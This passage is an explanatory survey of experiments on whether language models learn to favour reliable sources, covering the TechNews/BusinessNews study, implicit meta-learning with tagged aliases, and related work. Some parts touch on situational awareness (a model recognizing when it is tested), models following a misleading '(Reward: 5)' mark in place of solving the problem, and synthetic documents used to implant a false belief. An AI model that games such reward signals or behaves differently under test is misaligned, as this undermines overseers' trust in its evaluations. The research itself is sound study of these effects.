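# Synthetic-corpus experiments in which language models learn which sources are reliable

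## How the experiments are built and what they measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can write by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Developers train these models on enormous collections of documents, mostly from the web, which include encyclopedia articles, forum posts, advertisements and rumours. Since about 2023, a small number of studies have tested whether training on such a mixture also teaches a model which sources to rely on. Web text is poorly suited to these tests because researchers can't control how often each site is right, so they write artificial training sets, called synthetic corpora. Each statement carries a source tag, a string that marks where the statement comes from. The experimenter sets each source's reliability, which is the share of its statements that agree with the other evidence in the corpus.

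### Training on the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

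Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this procedure pretraining when the model learns language and general knowledge from a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Much of the work on source reliability uses fine-tuning because pretraining costs too much; Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) ruled it out as prohibitively expensive in *Taken out of context*.

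Pretraining fits a model to its training text without checking whether the statements in it are true. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) define the correct next word as the one that occurs in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which here means fitting a probability distribution to that of the training text. Pretraining can also be understood as compression, since a model with a low loss can encode its training text in few bits. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, sums this up as "models compress text, not reality". If half the documents in a corpus put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and half put it in Rome, and nothing else distinguishes the documents, a model minimizes its loss by giving each city a probability of one half.

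Mispredicting a false sentence adds as much to the training loss as mispredicting a true one, so it is not obvious why a model would come to favour a reliable source. Any incentive to treat sources differently would have to come from relations between documents, where learning what one document states makes another easier to predict.

### A corpus of eleven documents

A small example shows how that can happen. It follows the general plan of Berglund and colleagues, who used two conflicting sources and added untagged documents that match one of them. Here the tags are the random strings kvrmto and zpwlqe, the people are fictional, and each filled cell after the first column is a separate training document.

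| Person | Tagged kvrmto | Tagged zpwlqe | Untagged question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dunstan Pryle | kvrmto Dunstan Pryle is a glazier | zpwlqe Dunstan Pryle is a surgeon | What is Dunstan Pryle's job? Glazier |
| Orsa Templeby | kvrmto Orsa Templeby is a beekeeper | zpwlqe Orsa Templeby is a pilot | What is Orsa Templeby's job? Beekeeper |
| Wim Harkaday | kvrmto Wim Harkaday is a tailor | zpwlqe Wim Harkaday is a judge | What is Wim Harkaday's job? Tailor |
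| Ilke Barrowfen | kvrmto Ilke Barrowfen is a baker | zpwlqe Ilke Barrowfen is a plumber | (none) |

The eight tagged documents give the model no reason to favour either source. To predict the last word of a zpwlqe document, the model has to learn what zpwlqe documents contain, including any errors, and the same is true of kvrmto documents.

The three question-and-answer documents are corroborating documents, which carry no tag and always agree with kvrmto. Suppose that there are ten possible jobs, each a single token, and that the model first sees the question about Dunstan Pryle after training on both statements about him. A model that learned nothing from the statements can only guess among the ten jobs, which gives a loss of 2.30. A model that remembers both statements and weights them equally has a loss of 0.69. If it instead puts a probability of 0.9 on the kvrmto answer and 0.1 on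 the other, the loss falls to 0.11. With those probabilities reversed, the loss is 2.30, the same as guessing.

The same arithmetic covers sources that are right only some of the time. Let kvrmto match the answer in a share r of cases and zpwlqe in the remaining 1 − r, and let the model put weight w on the kvrmto answer. Its average loss on the answers is

L(w) = −r ln w − (1 − r) ln(1 − w).

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = r, so the best weight on a source equals its reliability. At r = 0.5 the tags don't improve prediction, and the lowest attainable loss is 0.69. That loss falls to 0.56 at r = 0.75 and 0.33 at r = 0.9.

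Memorization weakens a model's incentive to learn which sources are reliable. Experimenters often train a model on the same documents many times, and after a few passes it can memorize an answer from the question-and-answer document itself, without relying on a source's statement. Relying on sources is more useful when one statement helps answer many questions. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) uses statements that link a made-up alias to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each link helps the model answer six different questions about the alias, including questions about the person's occupation, nationality and dates.

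Also, each gradient descent update on a kvrmto document is calculated to lower the loss on that document, without accounting for questions in later batches. The arithmetic shows that favouring kvrmto would lower the loss on those questions, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces that preference, and how.

The corpus deliberately includes no corroborating document for Ilke Barrowfen, so no document rewards the model for calling her a baker rather than a plumber. If the trained model still answers "baker", and makes the corresponding choice for many people in her position, it has generalized from the other rows.

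### Learning from documents outside the prompt

When someone asks the trained model about Dunstan Pryle's job, the prompt contains only the question, so the model can draw on the tagged statements only through whatever trace they left in its parameters. Out-of-context learning is the use of information from training documents that do not appear in the prompt. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt, as when a user pastes the two statements above the question and the model reads the answer off them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model internalizes a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. The tests that matter here leave the statement out of the prompt.

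Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, reserves the related term "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions that take non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the context. In his example, a model immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out the year. Choosing "baker" for Ilke Barrowfen because kvrmto was right about three other people comes much closer to this definition than recalling that Dunstan Pryle is a glazier, which would hardly qualify.

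Experimenters must also keep the two kinds of learning separate during training. Training software commonly packs several short documents into one input, so a model could copy an answer from a neighbouring document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid this by giving each document its own input, padded to 64 tokens. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) pack documents together but block the model from using one document's tokens to predict another's.

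### Four abilities that "trust" runs together

When a model handles kvrmto and zpwlqe differently, "trusting one of them more" can refer to at least four abilities, each of which needs its own test.

The most basic test is whether the model can predict how a source writes. The experimenter supplies "zpwlqe Dunstan Pryle is a" and records the probability the model gives to "surgeon". The training loss measures exactly this kind of prediction for both tags, so a well-trained model should do well on both. A high probability for "surgeon" here is therefore not evidence that the model believes zpwlqe.

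Source attribution is the ability to name the document or source from which a fact came. For example, the correct answer to "Which source describes Dunstan Pryle as a surgeon?" is the source name zpwlqe. Khalifa and colleagues test this ability with documents that each have their own identifier. They fine-tune the model on sample questions whose answers end with the identifier of the supporting document. They then ask about documents that supplied no sample questions, because on the others the model might only be repeating a citation it had memorized. In one of their examples, a document says that a fictional Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, is made from the surnames of the four people in it, so a question that includes her name contains only one of the identifier's four parts.

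To measure source preference at recall, the experimenter asks what Ilke Barrowfen does without naming a source. Each of the two possible answers appeared once in training. Over many such people, a model without a preference should split evenly between the two answers, so a clear majority for the kvrmto answers shows a preference. Asking about Dunstan Pryle would not measure this preference, because "glazier" also appears in his question-and-answer document.

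The last ability concerns documents the model has not seen. Training continues on statements about new people, such as "kvrmto Tove Ashgarrick is a weaver" and "zpwlqe Bram Ollerset is a diver". Each statement has one tag, and no other document contradicts or corroborates it. Afterwards the experimenter asks, without tags, what these people do. If the answers follow the kvrmto statements more often than the zpwlqe ones, earlier training has changed how much the model internalizes from each source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose two-stage experiment has this form, named this implicit meta-learning. It is "meta" because the model has learned something about how to learn, and "implicit" because ordinary training produced it. The new batch contains no questions to predict, so internalizing more from kvrmto does not lower the loss on it.

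None of these abilities guarantees the next. A model can reproduce both sources perfectly and still divide its answers evenly when the question names neither. It can also cite its sources perfectly without having learned which one the untagged documents support. In theory, a model could even prefer one source's statements without being able to attribute them, if the tag affected how firmly it stored a statement but could not be retrieved later. Left-to-right training makes this a real possibility, because a document that opens with its tag trains the model to predict the content from the tag but not the tag from the content.

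People most easily confuse preference at recall with implicit meta-learning. The model has two stored answers about Ilke Barrowfen and could weight one above the other when the question arrives, but it has only one answer about Bram Ollerset. A model that gives the kvrmto answer in every conflict might still fully absorb a lone zpwlqe statement, because nothing contradicts it. A model might also internalize new kvrmto statements more strongly yet show no preference on old conflicts, if it stored both sides of those conflicts before it learned which tag was reliable.

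Related work studies sources that appear in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives a model the track records of fictional informants and measures how those records affect its use of their claims. It also describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates a poor estimate of a source's reliability from a failure to use a correct one. This distinction also matters for out-of-context tests. An even division of answers about Ilke Barrowfen could mean that the model never learned kvrmto's record, or that it did but the record has no effect on its answers.

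### True, consistent and useful

Papers in this field often call the better source's statements "true" when they usually mean only that the statements are consistent or useful. A statement is true if it agrees with the world, consistent if it agrees with the other documents in the corpus, and useful if learning it lowers the loss on other documents. Dunstan Pryle does not exist, so "Dunstan Pryle is a glazier" is consistent and useful but not true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say explicitly that by "true" they mean consistent with the question-and-answer pairs in the data, and by a reliable source they mean one whose information helps to predict other data.

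Usefulness can differ from the other two. In an example from the same paper, nml is an alias for Steve Jobs. The definition is true, but it barely helps answer when nml announced the iPhone 4s, because the product's name is enough to answer the question. Conversely, a question-and-answer pair can make the definition redundant. If the corpus gives abc's birthday as 20 July 356 BC, the model can work out that abc is Alexander the Great without the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore give only the century for dates before 1900 and only the decade for dates from 1900 to 1999, so that the definitions keep some of their value.

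False statements can also be useful. A popular misconception recurs in many documents, and a model that learns it from one will predict the others better. A source that is always wrong can be as useful as one that is always right if the questions have only two possible answers, since the model can reverse whatever the source states. With ten possible jobs, a source that is always wrong helps very little, because ruling out one job only lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.20. A source's usefulness therefore depends on the number of possible answers as well as on its reliability.

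### Why the tags are random and the facts invented

The names Wikipedia and 4chan appear many thousands of times in web text used for pretraining. If a model favoured statements tagged "Wikipedia" after fine-tuning, it would be unclear whether fine-tuning or pretraining was responsible. The word "define" also has a meaning from pretraining, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues replace it with random six-character strings and draw new strings each time they repeat the experiment. A consistent difference between the effects of two strings must then come from the documents the experimenter attached them to.

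Invented newspaper names give weaker protection against preferences a model already has from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues call their sources TechNews and BusinessNews and have them disagree about what certain chatbots do. A pretrained model might already favour TechNews on that subject. However, the experiment also includes a condition in which both sources are right half the time, and any preference that remains there cannot come from a difference in reliability.

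*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that it is hard to estimate how often a particular fact occurs in a modern training corpus, even with full access to the data. Its experiments therefore use invented facts that no model can have seen in training before, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compromise by defining invented aliases for real people, such as xyz for Cleopatra. A single short definition then bears on many questions, but the model must already have learned from pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen. If it gets a question about xyz wrong, it may have failed to internalize the definition, or it may never have learned much about Cleopatra.

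## Recalling the more reliable source when two sources disagree

The eleven-document corpus is modelled on an experiment by Berglund and colleagues. Their paper is about situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether someone is testing it. A model could pick up such knowledge from training documents about AI systems, but some of those documents will be outdated, mistaken or dishonest. Experiment 2 therefore tests whether a model can work out from its fine-tuning data which of two sources to follow.

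### TechNews against BusinessNews

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3-175B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The training data described 60 invented chatbots. Each had a description tagged TechNews that gave it a task, such as answering in German, and another tagged BusinessNews that gave it a different task. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included untagged descriptions that matched one of the two sources. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model for the tasks of the other 20, which had no untagged descriptions, and counted how often its answers matched TechNews.

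At 75% reliability, for example, the untagged descriptions match TechNews for 30 randomly chosen chatbots out of 40 and BusinessNews for the other 10. The researchers fine-tuned the model five times at each of four reliability levels. They reused the learning rate and batch size from an earlier, simpler task without retuning them.

| Reliability of TechNews | Chatbots on which TechNews is right | Test answers matching TechNews (mean of five runs) | Standard deviation |
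| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40 of 40 | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 36 of 40 | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 of 40 | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | 60% | 7 points |

At 90% reliability, all 100 test answers (20 chatbots in five runs) matched TechNews, even though TechNews had been wrong about four of the other 40 chatbots. The score at 100% reliability was two answers in a hundred lower, which is probably noise. Since the test chatbots had no untagged descriptions, the model must have generalized from the other 40.

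Berglund and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the more reliable source's answers "in all conditions". This can be true of only three of the four conditions, since at 50% neither source is more reliable.

### Whether 60% differs from chance

A model with no preference should match TechNews half the time in the 50% condition, and this model matched it 60% of the time. If the five runs are independent, the standard error of the mean is 0.07/√5, or about 3 percentage points. A t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 69%, which narrowly excludes the 50% expected by chance.

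I wouldn't be right to lean on that test alone, however, if the runs shared their data.

In Experiment 1 of the same paper, the researchers kept the fine-tuning and test sets fixed and changed only the random seed. If they did the same here, all five runs involve the same 20 chatbots, and a model that associates a chatbot's name more strongly with the TechNews task will probably choose that task in every run. In the worst case, the five runs provide little more information than a single result of 12 out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

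If the preference is real, the source names may cause it. TechNews was the better source in every unequal condition; making BusinessNews better in some runs would have separated the effect of the names from that of reliability. Still, a preference that yields 60% when the sources are equally reliable is too small to explain most of the rise to 92%.

### Proportional answers and winner-take-all answers

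The 75% condition is the most informative about how the model uses a source's record. Consider an ideal reader who sees TechNews match k of n untagged descriptions and starts with a uniform prior, under which every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The reader's average estimate of TechNews's reliability is then

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

With 30 matches in 40, this estimate is 31/42, or about 74%. A reader who answers in proportion to it gives the TechNews answer for about 74% of the test chatbots. A reader who always picks the likelier source gives the TechNews answer every time, because the probability that TechNews's true reliability exceeds one half is above 99.9%. The model's 92% lies between these two rates, closer to the second.

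The 90% condition gives similar evidence, with the model and the winner-take-all reader both at 100% and the proportional reader at 88%. At 100% reliability the two readers differ by only two points, which is too little to show which one the model resembles.

The 92% figure is how often the model agrees with TechNews, not how often it is right. Suppose that TechNews is also right about 75% of the test chatbots, and that the model gives the BusinessNews answer whenever it doesn't give the TechNews one. Always choosing TechNews would then be right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the model and only 62% for the proportional reader. Winner-take-all is therefore better for a reader who must give one answer. The training loss, however, depends on the probability assigned to each answer, so it is lower with the proportional weights.

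Whether the 92% shows that the model is overconfident depends on how the researchers turned its probabilities into answers. If they sampled each answer according to its probability (a temperature of 1), then the model gave the TechNews answers an average probability of about 0.92, well above 0.74. If they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often the answers are right, would score 100% by giving every TechNews answer a probability of 0.74. A model that gave them 0.51 would also score 100%.

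Under greedy decoding, a score of 92% is also compatible with an average probability of 0.74. The model could, for instance, give the TechNews answer a probability of 0.78 for 92% of the chatbots and 0.25 for the rest. Sampling at temperatures between 0 and 1 exaggerates a preference without making it absolute. For example, if the answers differ in a single token, a temperature of about 0.42 raises a probability of 0.74 to 0.92.

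Berglund and colleagues don't state how they sampled answers in Experiment 2. They used temperature 0 (greedy decoding) for one comparison in Experiment 1 and temperature 1 in Experiment 3, so we can't infer the method from their other experiments. The 92% result therefore shows that the model strongly prefers TechNews's answers, but not how well calibrated it is. Recording the probabilities of the two competing answers would have measured calibration directly.

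### Recalling a description and acting on it

The test requires the model only to state a chatbot's task, not to perform it, for example by replying in German when someone asks a German-speaking chatbot about the weather. In Experiment 1, when Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3-175B on repeated copies of a single description of each chatbot, it performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the figure rose to 17%. Recall was much easier, and even the smallest models eventually reached the best possible score.

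Experiment 2 used no paraphrases, so successful recall there is only weak evidence that the model would act on TechNews's descriptions. The researchers also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, but they call those early results inconclusive.

The successful result also has a less impressive possible explanation. Neither the untagged descriptions nor the test questions name a source, so a model could do well by learning that untagged text tends to agree with text tagged TechNews. The loss rewards exactly this regularity, which is about kinds of document and need not involve anything like a judgement that TechNews is accurate. Testing the model on tasks unlike the untagged descriptions would help show how far the preference extends, which is one reason the inconclusive harder version matters.

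### Later experiments with graded reliability

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) also varies how often a signal is right during fine-tuning, but the signal is a mark inside a multiple-choice question. Jia and Wu place "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option with probability p and beside a random wrong option otherwise, and always train the model to give the correct answer. At test time they put the mark beside a wrong option and count how often the model chooses it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed the misleading mark 5.3% of the time after training at p = 0.5 and 94.6% after training at p = 1, averaged over three runs.

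Jia and Wu tested intermediate values of p with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems that they converted to multiple choice. Curves fitted to the results reach their midpoints at about p = 0.86 to 0.94, whereas GPT-3 already strongly preferred TechNews when it was 75% reliable. The alternatives available to the models may explain much of this gap. Following the mark improves accuracy only if the mark is right more often than the model's own answers, and the models trained at p = 0.5 got 81–87% of the problems right without a mark. For an invented chatbot, the only alternative to TechNews is BusinessNews, so TechNews is the better guide as soon as its reliability passes 50%. Jia and Wu suggest that training may favour the mark because following it is easier to learn than solving the problem, but they didn't measure this.

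Their experiment also addresses the worry about source names. With a perfectly reliable mark on commonsense questions, models followed the misplaced mark at least 97% of the time, whether it was the nonsense word "Florp" or the word "Reward". A model can evidently learn to depend on a signal that has no meaning from pretraining. However, the mark is in the prompt at test time, whereas GPT-3 had to recall the conflicting descriptions from training. Jia and Wu also used greedy decoding, so their steep curves, like the 92%, can't be read as probabilities.

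Better evidence that training can produce proportional trust comes from *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026). It trains transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on numerical prediction tasks in which the prompt contains a description that is relevant with probability p. When the prompt contains no worked examples, the best possible predictor has an error of

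[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²]d.

Here τ₀² is the uncertainty about each unknown quantity without a description, τ² is the uncertainty that remains after a relevant description, and d is the number of quantities. A description that is relevant 75% of the time thus removes only 0.75², or 56%, of the error that an always-relevant one would remove. The trained networks came close to this optimum. When the reliability changed at test time, they still behaved as if it were the same as in training.

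Even without source tags, repetition can make a model favor an answer more strongly than the answer's share of the data would predict. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false answer made up 70% of the relevant data, and small models assigned it the higher probability in 85% of comparisons. Like greedy decoding, such a comparison shows which answer is more probable but not by how much.

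Ordinary language models respond much less consistently when the prompt states how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributes wrong answers to sources described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed the 20% source 1.3% of the time and the 90% source 58.6% of the time, while a Qwen model's rate stayed between 26% and 28%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also finds that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. Yet in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models moved towards the answer of a predictor described as right 0% of the time, when they should have moved away from it.

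Other training studies include conflicting facts or differences in credibility but don't grade sources by their record of accuracy. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continues pretraining on invented biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom have conflicting biographies, to study how a model handles the conflicts internally. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference to how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief in the claim on some tests. These results don't contradict the TechNews experiment, because all the documents supported the same claim and distinguishing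 credible institutions from obscure ones would not have helped the model in training.

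## Learning more from a trusted tag in later training

GPT-3 had trained on both descriptions of each test chatbot in the TechNews experiment, so the experiment tested its preference between them at recall. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a tag's reliability in earlier training changes how much a model learns from later documents that nothing contradicts.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first called the effect meta-out-of-context learning, in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023). They renamed it implicit meta-learning in their 2024 paper, which added several experiments.

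### Two stages of training

The researchers started from a database of 2.23 million notable people, dropped names with non-alphanumeric characters, and kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers between 2015 and 2018. They prepared six questions about each person, on gender, birth date, death date, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the questions, they replaced the name with an alias of five random characters (shortened to three in the examples below).

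Let kvrmto again be the reliable tag and zpwlqe the unreliable one. The definition "kvrmto xyz Cleopatra" then fits the answers to the questions about xyz, which include "Queen" and "Egypt". A zpwlqe definition names the wrong person. For instance, "zpwlqe abc Socrates" accompanies answers that describe abc as a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. All the answers about abc describe one real person from the database, who isn't Socrates.

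The 2023 version splits the 4,000 people at random into seven groups.

| People | Definition in training | Questions in training | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Reliable tag, right person | Yes | 1 |
| 1,000 | Unreliable tag, wrong person | Yes | 1 |
| 400 | None | Yes | 1 |
| 400 | None | Yes, with real names | 1 |
| 400 | Reliable tag, right person | No | 2 |
| 400 | Unreliable tag, right person | No | 2 |
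| 400 | None | No | Neither |

For each person in stage 1, five of the six questions go into the training data and the other is a test question. For everyone else, all six are test questions. The score is exact match, the share of test questions where the model's answer is identical to an accepted answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the stage 1 documents for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then on the stage 2 definitions for 10 epochs. Stage 1 has about 16,000 documents and stage 2 has only 800. With 256 documents per batch, stage 2 consists of about 40 parameter updates.

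They ran the whole procedure with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of people into groups. A preference for one source's name therefore can't explain a consistent gap, though it could in the TechNews experiment.

### What the model learns in stage 1

After stage 1, the model answered test questions about an alias better if it had trained on a correct definition than if it had trained on none. This was expected, because a correct definition also helps with the training questions. Wrong definitions made the answers slightly worse than no definition did, so the model had internalized some of them too, even though they could only hurt its answers to the training questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that usefulness for predicting other documents can't be the only reason a model internalizes a statement.

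The model scored well above zero even on aliases that appeared nowhere in training, because questions about gender or occupation have few likely answers. It also did not do much better on questions with real names than on questions with undefined aliases. Training on five answers about an alias evidently helps the model a lot with the sixth, so a definition can add little.

The stage 1 results alone don't show that the tags matter. A model that ignored the tags and absorbed every definition equally would still answer better about the reliable-tag group, because only those definitions name the right person.

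### Why the stage 2 gap is the main finding

Stage 2 removes this difficulty, because the definitions under both tags name the right person. Pythia still gave more correct answers about the aliases defined under the reliable tag, so it did not absorb the two sets of definitions equally.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with two new aliases, bgn and qwe. Before stage 2, the model answers "King" when asked what either did, a good guess because the data includes so much royalty. It then trains on "kvrmto bgn Darwin" and "zpwlqe qwe Curie". Afterwards it answers "Scientist" for bgn but still answers "King" for qwe. The illustration exaggerates the contrast, since in the experiment the two tags differ only in how often the model answers correctly.

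Stage 2 contains no questions on which the model could be penalized for relying on a zpwlqe definition, so nothing in that stage rewards it for treating the tags differently. The difference must come from how stage 1 changed the parameters.

The training losses rule out the simple explanation that the model failed to learn the text of the unreliable-tag definitions. Within each stage, the losses on the two kinds of definition are almost identical, so the model predicts the name from the tag and alias about equally well in both cases. It has memorized that "Curie" follows "zpwlqe qwe", but it makes less use of this when a question mentions only qwe.

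The researchers also ran a version in which the definition appears in the prompt, directly before the question. The model learned to rely on reliable-tag definitions and ignore the others, even for aliases it had never seen. This is ordinary in-context learning. In the two-stage experiment, the prompt contains neither the tag nor the name, so the tag can affect the model's answers only through its effect on training. The scores don't show whether the tag changes how the model stores a definition or how it later retrieves it. The researchers' gradient measurements and probes address that question.

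### How large the effect is

The paper plots its scores as curves, without a table of exact-match values, and describes the differences as small but significant. The 95% confidence intervals over the 20 seeds are very narrow.

With this much data, an accuracy gap of two percentage points between the tags would be statistically significant, though it would hardly matter in practice. Each run tests the model on about 400 people per tag, or about 8,000 over 20 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the tags would be at most about 0.8 points, even if the model always got a person's six questions either all right or all wrong.

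The gap is substantially larger when the question asks directly who the alias is. The researchers used four such questions, which ask what the alias's name is, what the alias means, what it stands for and who it is. No question of this kind appears in the training data. The model did better on reliable-tag aliases with all four questions, for people from both stage 1 and stage 2.

The larger gap has two likely causes. First, to answer "What is the name of bgn?", the model only has to produce the name from the definition. To say what bgn did, it must also use what it knows about Darwin, and it can fail at either step. Second, a model can often guess a person's gender but has almost no chance of guessing one name out of 4,000, so lucky guesses hide less of the difference between the tags.

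For stage 1 aliases with a wrong definition, the five training answers describe a different, real person. The model never gave that person's name in response to the name questions, so the answers alone did not enable it to state who the alias referred to.

### When a tag is right only some of the time

In the results so far, the stage 1 tag always shows whether a definition is correct. The researchers relaxed this by adding some reliable-tag definitions that name the wrong person and some unreliable-tag definitions that name the right one. They measure how well the tag still predicts correctness with α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that are correct, which is also the share of unreliable-tag definitions that are wrong.

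At α = 0.5 the tags carry no information, and the model ignored them. It internalized definitions according to whether they agreed with the answers about the alias. As α rose, the difference between the tags grew, and the model also answered questions more accurately about aliases that had correct definitions under the reliable tag.

At α = 0.95 the tag outweighed the evidence about the individual alias. On a name question, the model was more likely to repeat a wrong name that it had learned under the reliable tag than a right name that it had learned under the unreliable one. A careful reader would do the opposite. Suppose that a wrong person fits all five training answers by chance one time in 100 (an invented figure, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value). If an unreliable-tag definition fits all five answers, the odds that it is correct are

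(0.05 × 1) : (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 5.3 : 1,

or a probability of about 84%. A reliable-tag definition that contradicts even one of the answers has to be wrong, however good the tag's record is.

The TechNews experiment could not have revealed this kind of error, because the test chatbots had no untagged descriptions and the model could rely only on the source's record. Here the model had five answers about each alias and still followed the tag. One possible reason is that no training document asks for an alias's name, so a model that learns to repeat whatever name the reliable tag introduces is never penalized for the exceptions on that type of question.

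### Word order and the reversal curse

In the standard definition, the tag comes first, then the alias, then the name. The researchers tried all six orders and found that the effect depends heavily on which one is used.

| Order in the definition | Stage 2 gap on name questions | Stage 2 gap on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, alias, name | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, name | Yes | Yes |
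| Alias, name, tag | Not significant | Yes, but weaker |
| Name, alias, tag | No | Apparently, but with falling scores |
| Tag, name, alias | No | No |
| Name, tag, alias | No | No |

In the last three rows, the name comes before the alias. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure that Berglund and several of the same co-authors named the reversal curse. The test questions supply the alias and require the name or a fact about the person. Definitions that put the name first therefore teach the association in the wrong direction, so a tag has little to strengthen or weaken.

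The order with the name first and the tag last is a partial exception. On ordinary questions, it produced no significant difference after stage 1 (p = 0.14) but an apparent gap after stage 2. However, during stage 2, scores fell both on the unreliable-tag aliases and on aliases the model had never trained on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a cause other than implicit meta-learning, and this result shouldn't count as support for it.

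The third row is harder to explain. When the tag comes last, the model predicts the name before seeing the tag, so the update from predicting the name is the same whichever tag follows. Any effect of the tag has to come from predicting the tag itself. One would expect that effect to be weak, and the gap on name questions was not significant. But the gap on ordinary questions was highly significant (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸), though smaller than when the name came last.

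### Other models and other questions

Among the Pythia models, the effect first becomes visible at 1 billion parameters, and it tends to be stronger in larger models and in models trained with smaller batches. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B was the largest model named in these tests, so they don't show whether the effect keeps growing in much larger models.

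The researchers built a second dataset of about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions about each, such as its genre or its director's first name. Pythia-2.8B showed the effect here too, over 30 seeds. The gap on ordinary questions was smaller than in the dataset about famous people, which the researchers attribute to harder questions. Of the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed the effect on this dataset.

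The evidence from T5-3B is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. The paper cites T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads the whole input before producing an output, as showing that the effect isn't specific to models that only read from left to right. But according to the appendix, the stage 1 difference was barely visible on famous people, and neither the stage 1 nor the stage 2 difference seemed to be present on creative works. When the researchers trained T5 on all the data at once, accuracy fell as training went on, and they write that it isn't clear what was happening.

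Joint training worked better with Pythia. Training on a mix of the stage 1 and stage 2 documents for 20 epochs produced an effect about as strong as training in two stages. This result matters for whether the effect could arise in pretraining on the web, which has no separate stage for learning which sources are good. But it demonstrates a change in learning less directly, because the model is still learning what the tags indicate while it learns the definitions that have no questions, and the two processes may interact.

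### A model without pretraining, and an image classifier

Every experiment so far relies on what the model learned about famous people or works in pretraining. To avoid this, the researchers trained a small network from scratch, using the design of the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Each alias stands for a number from 0 to 99, and each question is whether that number appears in a list of eight. If xyz is 42, the answer for "2 31 95 42 8 27 6 74" is yes.

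The experiment used 8,000 aliases. Stage 1 included 12 training questions for each alias, half of which had the answer "yes". The stage 2 gap was small but highly significant over 50 seeds. The effect therefore does not require pretraining on ordinary language.

This experiment also shows that the effect depends on whether the definitions are useful to the particular learner. In principle, three lists with the answer "yes" are usually enough to identify an alias's number, since another number has only about a 7% chance of appearing in any one of them. The network had six such lists for each alias and still benefited from the definitions, so it must have been learning much less from the lists than they contain. With more questions per alias, its accuracy on the validation questions easily reached 99%, and correct definitions no longer made a difference in either stage. The network could then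 learn the numbers from the questions, so using the definitions, and therefore distinguishing the tags, no longer improved its predictions.

The image version uses a convolutional network, a type common in computer vision, with 28.6 million parameters. Each alias is a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits with a corresponding grid of letters. In a definition, the input is the digits with a row of black and white squares above them, which serves as the tag, and the network has to output all nine letters. In a question, a border highlights one digit, and the network has to output the letter for that position. For each alias, the researchers kept one position out of the training questions for testing.

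Training on all the groups together again produced better answers for aliases defined under the reliable tag. The effect required at least about 50 pairs of aliases and letter grids, and it grew with the number of pairs. Each training image was a fresh combination of handwritten digits, so the effect doesn't require repeated passes over identical documents, as in the language experiments, although the same aliases did recur.

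### A tag the model had never seen

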